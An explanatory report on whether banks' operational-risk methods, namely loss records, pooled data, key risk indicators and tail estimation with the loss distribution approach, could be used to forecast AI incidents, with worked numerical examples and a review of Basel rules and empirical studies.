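# Forecasting AI incidents with operational risk loss data and leading indicators

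## What operational risk and AI incidents are

Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. A bank suffers an operational loss when a clerk pays the same bill twice, its computers go down, or a trader hides bets from managers. A loan that is never repaid is a credit loss instead. Banks have recorded operational losses systematically for more than two decades, pooled the records and built forecasting models on them. People who develop, use and regulate artificial intelligence now have a similar problem, because AI systems also fail, mostly in small ways and occasionally in large ones. Several organisations have begun to collect records of these failures.

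### Operational risk in banks

The usual definition of operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree international rules for banks. The standard now in force, *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA are risk-weighted assets, the base for capital requirements), defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The definition includes legal risk, such as fines and settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. A fine for mis-selling is therefore an operational loss, but a loss from a bad business plan carried out honestly is not.

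Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, is the textbook case of operational risk. Nick Leeson ran its futures subsidiary in Singapore and was authorised only to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, a supposedly low-risk business. For two and a half years he also took large, unauthorised one-way positions on Japanese shares and bonds. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official British inquiry, explains that Leeson controlled both the trading and the office that settled and recorded the trades, so he could alter the records and hide losses in secret accounts. The bank's draft accounts for 1994 showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million when the hidden losses already exceeded £200 million. Then Japanese share prices fell. By 27 February 1995 the losses stood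 at £827 million, and closing the positions brought them to £927 million, against group capital of about £350 million two months earlier. Curti and Migueis, in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*, put the loss at $1.3 billion.

Falling share prices did the immediate damage, but the loss is classed as operational because of what lay behind it. The inquiry placed unauthorised and concealed trading first among the causes and a total failure of management second, according to Hansard (1995), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (AMA), which let banks set operational risk capital with their own models until the Committee withdrew them from January 2023, also classed market losses caused by operational failures as operational. Loan losses caused by operational failures, however, still counted as credit losses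 for capital purposes if banks had always kept them in their credit records. The boundary is therefore partly a convention, and it affects any analysis that uses these records.

The Committee sorts losses into seven event types:

- Internal fraud, which involves at least one insider, as at Barings.
- External fraud by outsiders, including forgery, theft and hacking.
- Employment practices and workplace safety, for instance injury claims and discrimination cases.
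- Clients, products and business practices, meaning a negligent or unintentional failure towards clients, or a flawed product.
- Damage to physical assets from natural disasters, terrorism or vandalism.
- Business disruption and system failures.
- Execution, delivery and process management, which takes in data entry errors, missed deadlines and disputes with suppliers.

The share of losses from each type of event varies widely between sets of banks. In Curti and Migueis's data on 300,549 loss events at 38 large US bank holding companies between 2000 and 2017, clients, products and business practices made up 78% of the more than $230 billion lost. In a record of 1,124 events at six large Korean banks between 2004 and 2009, that category made up only 22%, while internal and external fraud made up 61%. The wave of American mortgage litigation around the 2007–9 financial crisis probably explains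 much of the gap. Still, a Korean bank that relied on the US data would have overestimated the share of its losses from lawsuits and underestimated the share from fraud.

None of the seven types is specific to AI or any other technology. A bank whose chatbot misquoted the terms of a loan would presumably record the compensation under clients, products and business practices, and a transfer that a criminal obtained with a cloned voice would go under external fraud. Banks record only their own losses, so harm to a customer is included only if the bank pays for it.

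Basel II, the Committee's agreement of the mid-2000s, required banks that used their own models under the AMA to meet a standard comparable to a 99.9th percentile over one year, which is roughly the yearly loss that a bank would exceed once in a thousand years. Banks needed a minimum of only five years of loss history, so the Committee required four inputs to help make up for the limited data.

Internal loss data tie the estimate to the bank's actual losses. Each bank had to record losses above a collection threshold across all its material activities, and the Committee gave €10,000 as an example of a threshold. External loss data, from public sources or a pool of banks, add rare and severe events that a single bank may never have had. The Committee wanted these records to include the circumstances of each loss and the scale of the business where it occurred, so that another bank could judge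 whether the event was relevant to it. In scenario analysis, experienced managers and risk experts estimate how bad a plausible severe loss could be, and the bank then has to check their estimates against actual losses as they occur. Business environment and internal control factors measure present conditions, such as the quality of controls, and should make the estimate respond when those conditions improve or worsen.

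The Committee let banks choose the weights. It accepted that estimates from loss data alone could be unreliable where a business line had few recorded losses and a heavy tail (the tail is the rare, very large losses), and that scenarios and control factors might then count for more. Banks would then rely more on judgement where they had little loss data to check it against.

### Key risk indicators

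Banks usually measure their business environment and controls with key risk indicators (KRIs), which are quantities they measure regularly because a change in one should show that the risk of loss is changing. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, describes KRIs as a natural way to bring control factors into a capital model. Kim and Won (2011), in *Supervising Operational Risks*, report a survey of eighteen Korean banks that tracked an average of 193 KRIs each, with definitions that varied from bank to bank. To make the data comparable, Kim and Won chose thirty KRIs, gave them common definitions and collected monthly values from six large banks between January 2007 and June 2010.

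One of the thirty KRIs is the number of customer complaints per trillion won of assets (very roughly a billion US dollars at the time). The average was 0.48 and the median 0.36, so a bank with 200 trillion won of assets would receive about 95 complaints in an average month. Dividing by assets matters because a big bank will receive more complaints than a small one even if it treats its customers equally well. Assets stand in for exposure, the amount of activity in which a failure could happen. Another KRI is the number of minutes internet banking was down. Its average was 25 and its median zero, so at least half of the readings showed no failure, and occasional long outages produced the average.

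Complaints and outages are problems that have already happened, if only on a small scale. Kim and Won also counted cases of "convenient handling" above 100 million won, in which staff let a regular customer withdraw money without the usual identity card and registered stamp. This usually causes no loss, but a dishonest employee could use the same habit to empty an account. In principle, a count like this is a better candidate for a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the losses it should forecast. Only data can show whether it does so in practice.

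### AI incidents

No definition of an AI incident is as widely accepted as the Basel definition of operational risk is among banks. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no consensus as of July 2025. Its own working definition includes both events that caused harm and events that could have caused harm but did not. Two definitions are worth knowing in detail because two public collections of incidents use them.

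The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, requires harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which at least one AI system, through its development, its use or a malfunction, leads "directly or indirectly" to harm of one of four kinds:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
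- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Perset and Aranda call an event that "could plausibly lead to" such harm an AI hazard, and they count near misses as hazards. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions for a reporting form that governments could share. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which gathers cases from news media, also uses them.

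The AI Incident Database, an online archive run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, counts near harm as well as harm. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which "an AI system is implicated". Near harm means that the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and that something outside the system stopped it. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, that is near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, it usually is not, because the safeguard was part of the system. Under the OECD's definitions, the event the worker stopped is only a hazard, but the Database records it as an incident with its own number.

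The word "alleged" also means that the Database's editors record what public sources report without ruling on whether each claim is true. To judge the part AI played, they use a rough test of whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The OECD's "directly or indirectly" sets no such test. Its definition also covers development, so training a model on copyrighted material could be an incident before anyone has used the model.

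Laws draw the line in still other places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists a further difficulty. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people in separate deployments, is one incident or many. The Database's editors attach a later lawsuit or news story to the existing record, and may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident while giving a separate record to some of the events within it. This matters for forecasting because different but equally sensible rules would produce a different count from the same facts. Banks have a milder form of this problem, since the Basel Committee told each bank to write its own criteria for losses from related events over time.

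AI incidents are also harder to measure and record than a bank's loss events. Each loss event has a monetary amount, so analysts can add events together and compare their severity, meaning the size of each loss. There is no agreed unit for adding a wrongful arrest to a copyright infringement. The harm from an AI system often falls on someone other than the firm that built or used it, so the firm may not record the incident in its books or even know that it happened.

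### Three things a forecast could be about

"Forecasting AI incidents" can mean at least three things: predicting how many incidents will be reported next year, how often harm occurs per unit of use, or how bad the rare worst case is. Good evidence for one of these forecasts can be nearly useless for another.

The reported count is the easiest to check, since anyone can wait a year and look. It is also the furthest from what most people care about. Roughly, and leaving aside false reports, it is a product:

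reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the share of incidents that appear in the record. Suppose a hypothetical chatbot holds 100 million conversations in a year, one in a million causes harm, and one harmful case in ten reaches a database. There are 100 harmful cases and 10 records. The next year, use triples, the developer halves the rate of harm, and journalists become twice as likely to report a case. Now there are 150 harmful cases and 30 records. The count has tripled and total harm has risen by half, although each conversation is half as likely to cause harm. Someone with only the database could not tell whether the chatbot had become safer or more dangerous. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of coverage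 bias. Database coverage probably favours wealthy countries, prominent companies and reporting in English.

Before relying on an AI system, a hospital or an insurer would want to know its rate of harm per unit of use. Calculating that rate requires a denominator, meaning a measure of use. Banks have rough denominators in their assets, deposits and loans, which let Kim and Won compare complaints at banks of different sizes. For AI, the natural denominators are things like miles driven or conversations held, and for most systems only the company that runs them knows the figure. A rate also goes out of date when the system changes. Atherton and McGregor point out that a product can keep its brand name for years while its underlying technology changes substantially.

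Averages are a poor guide to the worst case, which lies in the tail of the loss distribution. Curti and Migueis found that the average quarterly operational loss across their sample was $183 million, while the median was $12 million and three quarters of the observations were below $62 million. Part of that spread comes from differences in bank size, but much of it comes from extreme events. These events also usually make the severity of losses vary more from year to year than their frequency (how many occur in a period). At Barings, about a quarter of the total gross loss came on a single day. For AI, Perset and Aranda reserve the word disaster for a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may exceed its capacity to cope. They add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which a model that treats each event as separate would not capture.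 Disasters are rare by definition, so forecasters will have few past cases to learn from, and possibly none.

Banks have studied the frequency of losses, their exposure to them, and the rare, extreme cases for longer than anyone has done so for AI, and they have better records. The question is whether their methods (loss records, pooled data, risk indicators and expert scenarios) can forecast serious AI failures, and what AI incident records would need to contain for that to work.

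## How loss records are turned into estimates of rare large losses

The AMA required banks to estimate the once-in-a-thousand-years loss, but many had no more than ten or fifteen years of records. Most of these banks used the loss distribution approach, which combines a frequency distribution and a severity distribution into a distribution of yearly losses. The arithmetic for a simple case fits on half a page and makes it easy to see the weaknesses that eventually caused the method to fail.

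### The loss distribution approach

Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2015), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, describe how large US banks applied the method. A bank first sorts its loss events into groups, usually by event type and then by business line, so that each group holds events of a similar kind. For each group it then takes four steps:

1. Count the events and fit a frequency distribution. Most banks use the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. It needs only that average, written λ. If λ is 20, about nineteen years in twenty will have between 12 and 29 events.
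2. Fit a severity distribution, a curve that gives the probability of a loss of each size. The curve has to extend far beyond the largest loss in the record.
3. Simulate many years. For each one, a computer draws a number of events from the frequency distribution, draws a size for each event from the severity distribution, and adds up the sizes.
4. Sort the simulated years by total loss and read off the total that only one year in a thousand exceeds. This is the 99.9% level.

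The result is the loss that the bank has a 0.1% chance of exceeding next year, provided that next year resembles the years in the record. In the general case that Rachev, Chernobai and Menn set out, the bank has 56 groups (eight business lines times seven event types), and its capital charge is the sum of their 99.9% values.

A cruder version skips the fitted curve and draws loss sizes at random from the bank's own past losses. US supervisors recommended it as a benchmark for banks' models (Curti and Migueis, 2016, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses*). It probably underestimates the tail, because no simulated loss can be larger than the bank's largest past loss, and loss histories rarely go back more than fifteen years.

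### A worked example

Suppose a bank has recorded 100 losses above $100,000 in five years, or 20 a year. Assume that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a common choice for heavy tails. The share of losses larger than an amount x is then

(u/x)^α

where u is the threshold of $100,000 and α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is 1.25, about 42% of the losses exceed $200,000, 5.6% exceed $1 million and 0.3% exceed $10 million.

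To estimate α, the bank divides each loss by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm of each result, and divides the number of losses by the sum of the logarithms. If the 100 logarithms add up to 80, α is 100/80, or 1.25. The usual standard error is α divided by the square root of the number of losses, which gives 0.125.

With a tail this heavy, a shortcut can replace the simulation. In the very worst years, one enormous loss usually makes up most of the total, so the yearly total that the bank exceeds once in 1,000 years is close to the single loss that it exceeds once in 1,000 years. The bank expects λ × (u/x)^α losses above x in a year. Setting this equal to 1 − q, where q is the confidence level, and solving for x gives the single-loss approximation:

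x ≈ u × (λ/(1 − q))^(1/α)

With λ at 20 and q at 0.999, the fraction in the brackets is 20,000. Raising it to the power 1/1.25 gives about 2,760, so the estimate is $276 million. The shortcut leaves out the year's other losses, but the fitted curve implies an average yearly total of only about $10 million.

Uncertainty about α matters far more. Moving α up by one standard error, to 1.375, lowers the estimate to $134 million, and moving it down by one, to 1.125, raises the estimate to $665 million. Moving it two standard errors either way gives a range from $74 million to $2 billion. Uncertainty about frequency has little effect by comparison, since a true rate of 18 or 22 losses a year would give $254 million or $298 million. Even these ranges may be too narrow. *Operational risk models and asymptotic normality of maximum likelihood estimation* (2016) cautions that the theory behind such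 standard errors generally holds only for large samples, which are rare in operational risk.

The ranges also assume that losses follow the Pareto curve. Among 100 losses from this curve, the largest would typically be around $5 million. The bank is estimating a loss about fifty times larger than any it has recorded, and it has no data to confirm that the curve holds at that size. For a single loss expected once in twenty years, the same curve gives $12 million, with a one-standard-error range of $8 million to $21 million. Ames and colleagues suggested that regulators could use a lower level, such as 95%, and scale it up with a fixed multiplier. That would make the figure more stable, but nobody could check the multiplier.

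### Why one loss moves the estimate so much

Adding a single event to the example's record, or removing some of the small ones, has the following effects:

| Record | α | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 losses, as above | 1.25 | $276 million |
| One more loss, of $110,000 | 1.26 | $260 million |
| One more loss, of $10 million | 1.19 | $404 million |
| One more loss, of $100 million | 1.16 | $507 million |
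| Half the losses between $100,000 and $200,000 missing | 0.99 | $1.5 billion |

Adding one $10 million loss to the record raises the estimate by $128 million, even though the fitted curve implies that this bank will have a loss that large about every sixteen years. The added loss lowers α only slightly, but the estimate raises 20,000 to a power that depends on α, so a slight change in α has a large effect. Oddly, adding one more small loss, as in the second row, lowers the estimate, because it makes the typical loss look smaller.

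The same thing happens with real records. Ames and colleagues fitted a lognormal curve, another common choice, to one group of losses at an anonymized US bank. Many pairs of parameter values fitted the data almost equally well, and the capital they implied could be $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion. The outliers may be the most informative observations here, so discarding them or reducing their influence, which could stabilize the model in most statistical work, would also remove much of what the bank wanted to learn. The problem was already well known, and Ames and colleagues cite several papers on it, including Opdyke and Cavallo (2012) and Zhou, Durfee and Fabozzi (2014).

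Pooling loss data spreads the instability from bank to bank. ORX, the largest pool, had 65 member firms and about 350,000 loss events when Ames and colleagues wrote. It removes names and descriptions from the events before sharing them, leaving the region, business line and event type. This protects the bank that lost the money, but other banks can't show that the loss is irrelevant to them. Penalties for rigging LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, could raise the estimates of banks that had no part in setting it. Commerzbank once reported a lower capital ratio because of new events in external databases that represented damage claims across the industry. GlobalCapital's *The madness of operational risk* called this result bizarre.

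After a large loss, a bank also tends to fix the weakness that caused it, and its competitors often do the same, so the risk of a repeat probably falls even as the loss raises the estimate. In principle, scenario analysis and control factors could correct for this, but Ames and colleagues report a broad view in the industry that US regulators, wary of banks gaming the inputs, would let these adjustments raise a capital figure and never lower it.

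### What a collection threshold does to the fit

A bank's loss record leaves out losses below the collection threshold. An analyst who fits an ordinary lognormal curve to it as though it were complete will overestimate the typical loss and underestimate how often losses occur. The analyst will also underestimate the spread of sizes, which can make the tail look thinner than it is. The correct method fits the curve to loss sizes given that they exceed the threshold, then raises the estimated frequency to account for the missing smaller losses.

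A pure Pareto tail makes this easy, since α is the same above any threshold, but choosing the threshold is still hard. Raising it from $100,000 to $1 million would leave the example bank with about one loss a year, too few to estimate the tail. A very low threshold gives plenty of data, but mostly on routine errors, which may not follow the same curve as disasters.

Incomplete reporting is a more serious problem than a high reporting threshold that everyone follows. In the last row of the table, the bank has recorded every large loss but missed half of its losses between $100,000 and $200,000, the ones that staff would most easily overlook. The estimate rises more than fivefold because the large losses now make up a bigger share of the record. Collections built from news reports probably have this problem to a large degree, since striking losses are more likely to become public than ordinary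 ones.

### Fitted tails with no finite mean

When α is above 1, the average Pareto loss is u × α/(α − 1), which is $500,000 in the example. As α falls towards 1 the average grows without limit, and at 1 or below it is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives the simple example of dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. The result has an infinite mean because very small numbers, which produce enormous results, come up just often enough. The average of such data never converges as more data are added. It changes slowly for a while, then jumps when a new largest value arrives.

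No bank can lose an infinite amount, so an infinite expected loss is a property of the fitted curve. In practice, the expected loss depends on where the analyst cuts the curve off. Anand, Kushwaha and Jayadev (2024), in *A few rotten apples*, studied 3,341 loss events at a large government-owned Indian bank between 2007 and 2020. The ten largest made up 37% of total losses and the hundred largest 81%. Their scaling parameter of 1.34 appears to be α + 1 in the notation used here, so α would be about 0.34, far below 1. But a curve with such a heavy tail probably does not fit the largest losses. It would make the 99.5th percentile almost eight times the 99th, while in their yearly figures for the bank's branches the ratio was less than two. The bank is also unusual in that many of its frauds began as loans that borrowers did not repay.

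An infinite mean also makes it unreliable to add up the 99.9% values of separate groups. Adding them normally looks cautious, because independent groups seldom have their worst years together. By the single-loss approximation, merging two identical, independent groups multiplies the estimate for one group by 2^(1/α), whereas adding their separate estimates multiplies it by 2. If α is 1.25, the merged multiplier is 1.74, so the sum is higher than the merged estimate. If α is 0.8, the multiplier is 2.38, and the sum is too low. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to these effects when the AMA was still new.

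### How the AMA gave way to a formula

By the early 2000s, several operational losses had exceeded a billion dollars, so banks had good reason to measure the risk. In *Capital and Risk*, de Fontnouvelle, DeJesus-Rueff and colleagues used newly available loss data to model operational risk at international banks while regulators were still finishing the rules. Basel II, agreed in 2004, offered banks the advanced measurement approach (AMA) and two simpler methods. One set capital at 15% of average gross income, and the other used percentages that varied by business line. US regulators, however, required the largest banks to use the AMA.

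Ames and colleagues found that operational risk's share of required capital rose from 9% to 13% between 2008 and 2012 at sixteen European, Australian and Canadian banks. The median share at eight US banks in mid-2014 was 24%. Ames and colleagues thought the difference more likely came from more conservative models at the US banks than from US banks being twice as risky.

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed replacing the AMA with a fixed formula. It argued that the AMA was too complex, and that banks modelled the risk in such different ways that their capital ratios were hard to compare. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016) objected that the formula was unstable and insensitive to risk. They also found it super-additive, meaning that a merged bank could need more capital than the two original banks combined.

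The version that the Committee adopted in 2017 multiplies two numbers. One grows with the bank's volume of business, which the bank measures from its income statement. The other is the internal loss multiplier:

multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

B is the business-volume number, and L is fifteen times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. The multiplier is 1 when L equals B, rises only to 1.24 when L is twice B, and is 0.54 for a bank with no losses. One large loss therefore moves the requirement far less than it would under the AMA, and the formula does not estimate the tail.

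*Does Basel's op risk internal loss multiplier add up?* explains that Basel lets each jurisdiction set the multiplier to one, which removes a bank's loss history from the capital calculation. The EU has done this, and Britain has chosen to do the same in rules scheduled for January 2027. Until those rules begin, British banks with permission can still use an AMA model, which takes their losses into account. Canada kept the multiplier for its larger banks.

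The current US rule still includes the AMA. Regulators proposed a replacement in 2023, which banks fiercely opposed, then rescinded it in March 2026 and proposed a new version. *Capital Recalibration*, a guide by the law firm Moore & Van Allen, explains that the new version would end the use of internal models for operational risk and set capital by business volume. The proposal omits the loss multiplier, which banks had criticised as an unreliable predictor of future losses, but regulators asked for comments on restoring it. In March, Travis Hill, who chairs the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, doubted that regulators could measure operational risk accurately with any complex formula, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that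 she expected a vote on the final rule by the end of the year, as Schroeder (2026) reported in *Bowman*.

The nine bank holding companies that would have to use the new method have $1,745 billion in operational risk-weighted assets under the current models and would have $927 billion under the proposal, according to regulators' estimates reproduced in Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026). Both estimates cover the same banks at the same date, so the difference comes entirely from the method.

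Under the US proposal, banks must still collect loss records. Regulators used these records to justify a 70% reduction in the income and expenses counted for investment management and some other services, where past losses had been low. The regulators were thus willing to use pooled records to compare broad types of activity, but not to set one bank's requirement from its own losses.

### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

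The first step of the method assumes that loss events arrive independently, an assumption that has already failed in banking. Careless mortgage lending was widespread before the 2007–9 financial crisis, and this one practice led to so many legal claims that they came to dominate the loss databases. Ames and colleagues still regarded this as an exception. They found it hard to imagine why a huge fraud, severe property damage and a rogue trader would all occur together.

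AI failures may usually arrive together, because many firms build on the same model. Suppose that 200 firms use one model and each can expect one serious failure in ten years. If the failures are independent, the firms will have about 20 a year in total and rarely more than 30. If every failure comes from a flaw in the shared model that hits all the firms at once, the average is still 20 a year, but each year has a 10% chance of 200 failures and otherwise has none. Five years of records would then have a 59% chance of showing no failures. Those records cover 1,000 firm-years, but they amount to only five observations for estimating how often such flaws occur.

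A record with many losses can have the same problem. Suppose the 100 losses in the worked example came from only ten flaws, and losses from the same flaw were similar in size. The record then holds about ten independent observations. The standard error of α rises from 0.125 to about 0.4, and the range for one standard error runs from $41 million to more than $10 billion.

An analyst can partly repair this by counting each flaw as one event, with the combined harm at all the firms as its severity. Flaws are more nearly independent of one another than the failures they cause. But there will be few flaws, and the severity of each will depend on how many firms use the model. If use is growing, losses from past flaws will understate the possible loss from the next one. One model may also handle customer service, fraud checks and programming at the same firm, so a flaw could cause losses of several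 event types at once. That weakens the reassurance Ames and colleagues drew from the variety of bank losses.

The method also works only if future losses resemble those in the record. Banks change over time, and Ames and colleagues complained that modellers gave little attention to trends in how often losses occur. AI systems change much faster, because developers replace or retrain them within months. If the firm in the worked example changed models every six months, its five-year record would cover ten models, and only about ten of the 100 losses would come from the current one. Using those ten alone gives the same very wide range as before. Using all 100 gives a narrower range, but the estimate mostly describes systems the firm has retired.

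Loss records from older models may remain more useful for estimating severity than frequency. The cost of a failure depends partly on what a firm lets the system do, such as the largest payment it can make without approval, and that limit can stay the same through several changes of model. Once the firm let a newer system make larger payments, though, even an accurate record of past losses would lead it to underestimate the worst case.

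## Do past bank losses predict later ones?

The loss distribution approach assumes that a bank's past losses predict its future ones. One bank can hardly test this with its own records, since even fifteen years of data cover only sixty quarters and perhaps one or two very large losses. A proper test needs pooled loss data, meaning loss events from many firms recorded to one standard. Most of the evidence comes from two pools, one that the Federal Reserve requires large American banks to supply and one that banks set up themselves.

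### How the pools work

The Federal Reserve collects loss events every quarter on form FR Y-14Q. In the years that researchers have studied, the form covered bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets, and each had to report its complete history from when it began recording losses systematically. The form that the Federal Reserve (2012) published has one row for each event. The bank enters the gross loss, any recovery, the event type, the business line, and the collection threshold that applied in that part of the bank. It also states whether it has changed the record since an earlier quarter. Curti and Migueis, two Federal Reserve economists, note that the data go through quality checks, including regular examinations.

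Each event also has dates of occurrence, discovery and accounting, and FR Y-14Q has a column for each. ORX's *Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2011), the rulebook of the banks' consortium, gives the example of a theft on 10 November 2003 that the bank notices on 15 December and books as a loss on 15 January 2004. The gaps are usually much longer. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020), in *Operational and cyber risks in the financial sector*, analysed more than 700,000 events from 74 ORX banks between 2002 and 2017. Discovery took 251 days on average, and booking the loss took another 184. Internal fraud and improper business practices stayed hidden for longer than most events. So at the end of any year, a bank's count of the losses that occurred in that year is far from complete.

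ORX began in 2002, and banks join it voluntarily. After five years it had 36 members and a database of 63,554 loss events, according to *ORX report rounds up loss events for members*. *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on a database of 1,292,110 events and €674 billion in gross losses. Members submit data four times a year and must report every loss of €20,000 or more.

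Under the rulebook, losses with the same underlying cause are a single event, however many customers or transactions they affect. If a bank rounds every customer's interest in its own favour and later has to refund them all, that is one event. An outbreak of disease in Hong Kong that disrupts three business lines and the head office is also one event, although the bank files four linked records. But if one employee makes several unrelated mistakes over a year, each mistake is a separate event. Estimates of how often things go wrong depend heavily on rules like these.

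Members also report their gross income every quarter as a measure of exposure. It has to cover the same operations as the losses, so a bank that leaves out its American losses must leave out its American income too. For losses of €10 million or more, banks add details such as the alleged causes, the type of claimant and the role the bank played. Some of the largest losses enter the pool late, because a bank that sets money aside for a lawsuit may withhold the amount until the case is settled. Otherwise, the other side might be able to obtain the figure.

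ORX tests the data before members see them. If a record looks wrong, the accounting firm PwC contacts the bank that sent it and passes the answer back. Each bank is also supposed to have its data independently reviewed once a year. In return, members get benchmarks against their peers and event-level data they can download for their own models, as ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* explains. A bank that leaves cannot take its data with it, so a bad run of losses stays in the history.

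Loss records no longer affect European banks' capital requirements. Banks with a business indicator (a measure of size) above €750 million must still keep ten years of loss data, according to the European Banking Authority's *Final Report on RTS Operational risk losses mandates* (2025).

### What press reports miss

Before researchers had such pools, they mostly used collections that commercial firms built from public sources such as news stories and court filings. Curti and Migueis cite a well-known study by Chernobai, Jorion and Yu that used 2,426 events from one of these collections, IBM's Algo FIRST database. The supervisory data that Curti and Migueis use contain 300,549 events.

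Part of that difference arises simply because the press doesn't report $25,000 processing errors. But the public collection probably misses many large losses as well. In the data for Curti and Migueis's 2016 study, the average bank had 28 losses above $1 million per year. Over the sample's 240 bank-years, that is roughly 6,700 such losses at only 31 banks, nearly three times the whole public sample. The ratio is rough because the two collections cover different firms and years, but it seems unlikely that a press-based collection caught most million-dollar losses, let alone the smaller ones, which turn out to be more useful for prediction.

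### The 2016 study: next year's bad outcome

Curti and Migueis tested whether a bank's loss history helps to forecast how large its losses could be in a bad year. They looked for measures from earlier years that were associated with a high total loss for a bank in a given year, mainly using quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome for a bank with given characteristics, while a regression for the 95th percentile estimates the level that such a bank would exceed in only one year out of twenty. It penalises a forecast that is too low nineteen times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so about 5% of the observations lie above the fitted line.

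In its simplest form, the equation is:

95th percentile of yearly losses = α + β × past frequency + effects of the controls

Past frequency is the bank's average yearly number of losses above $100,000, from the start of its record up to the previous year. The controls are the bank's equity and liabilities, supervisors' rating of its risk management, and whether the economy was in recession. Curti and Migueis estimated β at about $4.6 million. If two banks had similar balance sheets, but one had averaged 60 losses above $100,000 a year and the other 80, the second bank's one-in-twenty-year loss would be about $93 million higher.

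Curti and Migueis treat past losses as a proxy for things that are hard to measure and slow to change, such as the quality of controls and the appetite for risk, rather than as a cause of future losses. Their estimate for the average year fits this reading. One more past loss a year went with about $1.9 million more in expected losses. In a typical bank-year, losses above $100,000 averaged $2.2 million, so a bank that used to have one more loss a year than its peers apparently goes on having about one more.

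They ran the same regression with three other measures of loss history: the average yearly total, the average loss size, and a simulated estimate of the 95th percentile. The simulation was the cruder version of the loss distribution approach, the one that uses the bank's own past losses instead of a fitted curve.

| Measure of past losses | Link with the 95th percentile, on its own | With controls | With controls and firm fixed effects |
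|---|---|---|---|
| Number of losses above $100,000 | $11.3 million more per loss | $4.6 million more per loss | $2.7 million more per loss |
| Average yearly total | Higher | No clear link | Lower |
| Average size of a loss | Higher | No clear link | Lower |
| Simulated 95th percentile | Higher | No clear link | Lower |

Each measure predicted later losses on its own, but largely because big banks have more and bigger losses than small ones. Once the regression included the bank's balance sheet, only the count of losses still helped, and its effect fell by more than half. The evidence for that remaining effect is modest. Its p-value was 0.06, so a link at least this strong would appear about 6% of the time if there were none. The simulated percentile, which was meant to be the more sophisticated measure, added nothing beyond the count. This counts against the AMA, whose purpose was to estimate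 a bank's tail losses from its loss history.

The last column adds a firm fixed effect, a separate constant for each bank that absorbs whatever stays the same about it over the period. The regression then compares each bank only with itself at other times, and three of the four measures change sign. A bank whose past losses were higher than its own norm could expect a less severe bad year in future. Curti and Migueis attribute this to mean reversion. Most banks had at most one enormous loss in such a short sample. In a bank that had one, average past losses were low before it and high afterwards, when no second one followed. Banks may also fix what went wrong, but the pattern would appear even if they didn't.

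The count doesn't have this problem because one huge loss adds only one to it. Curti and Migueis also split the count at $1 million. Having more losses between $100,000 and $1 million was associated with a worse 95th percentile, while having more losses above $1 million was associated with a better one. The second result deserves little weight because banks with many small losses also have many large ones (the correlation between the two counts is 0.94), and a regression cannot reliably separate their effects. The result for smaller losses is more plausible, since they are numerous enough to show a steady rate. In an average year a bank had 240 losses above $100,000, and all but 28 of them were under $1 million.

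### The later study: next quarter's losses

Curti and Migueis released a second study as a working paper in January 2023, with more banks, more events and a different design. It covers 38 banks and 1,266 firm-quarters, and predicts a bank's total losses in the next quarter from its losses over the previous four. All amounts are in logarithms, so the results are expressed as percentages and a single very large loss cannot dominate the fit.

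They first ran the regression without any loss history, using only the bank's total assets, its mix of interest and other income, its return on equity, its capital ratio, the volatility of its share price, the time it had spent under the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests, and an index of economic conditions. These controls gave an adjusted R² of 0.677. R² is the share of the variation in losses that a regression accounts for, and the adjusted version allows for the number of variables. Adding the bank's average past total loss raised the adjusted R² to 0.738. Replacing that total with separate variables for frequency and severity raised it to 0.778.

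Bank size accounts for most of the relationship between past and later losses. The correlation between the logarithms of a bank's assets and its next quarter's losses is about 0.77, so assets alone account for a little under 60% of the variation in log losses.

Loss history still explained about a third of the variation that the controls had left unexplained. For a bank with a predicted loss of $12 million, the sample median, about two thirds of actual outcomes would fall between $4 million and $35 million with the controls alone, if the errors are roughly normal. Including frequency and severity would narrow that range to about $5 million to $29 million. This is a real improvement, but the range is still wide for a forecast only three months ahead.

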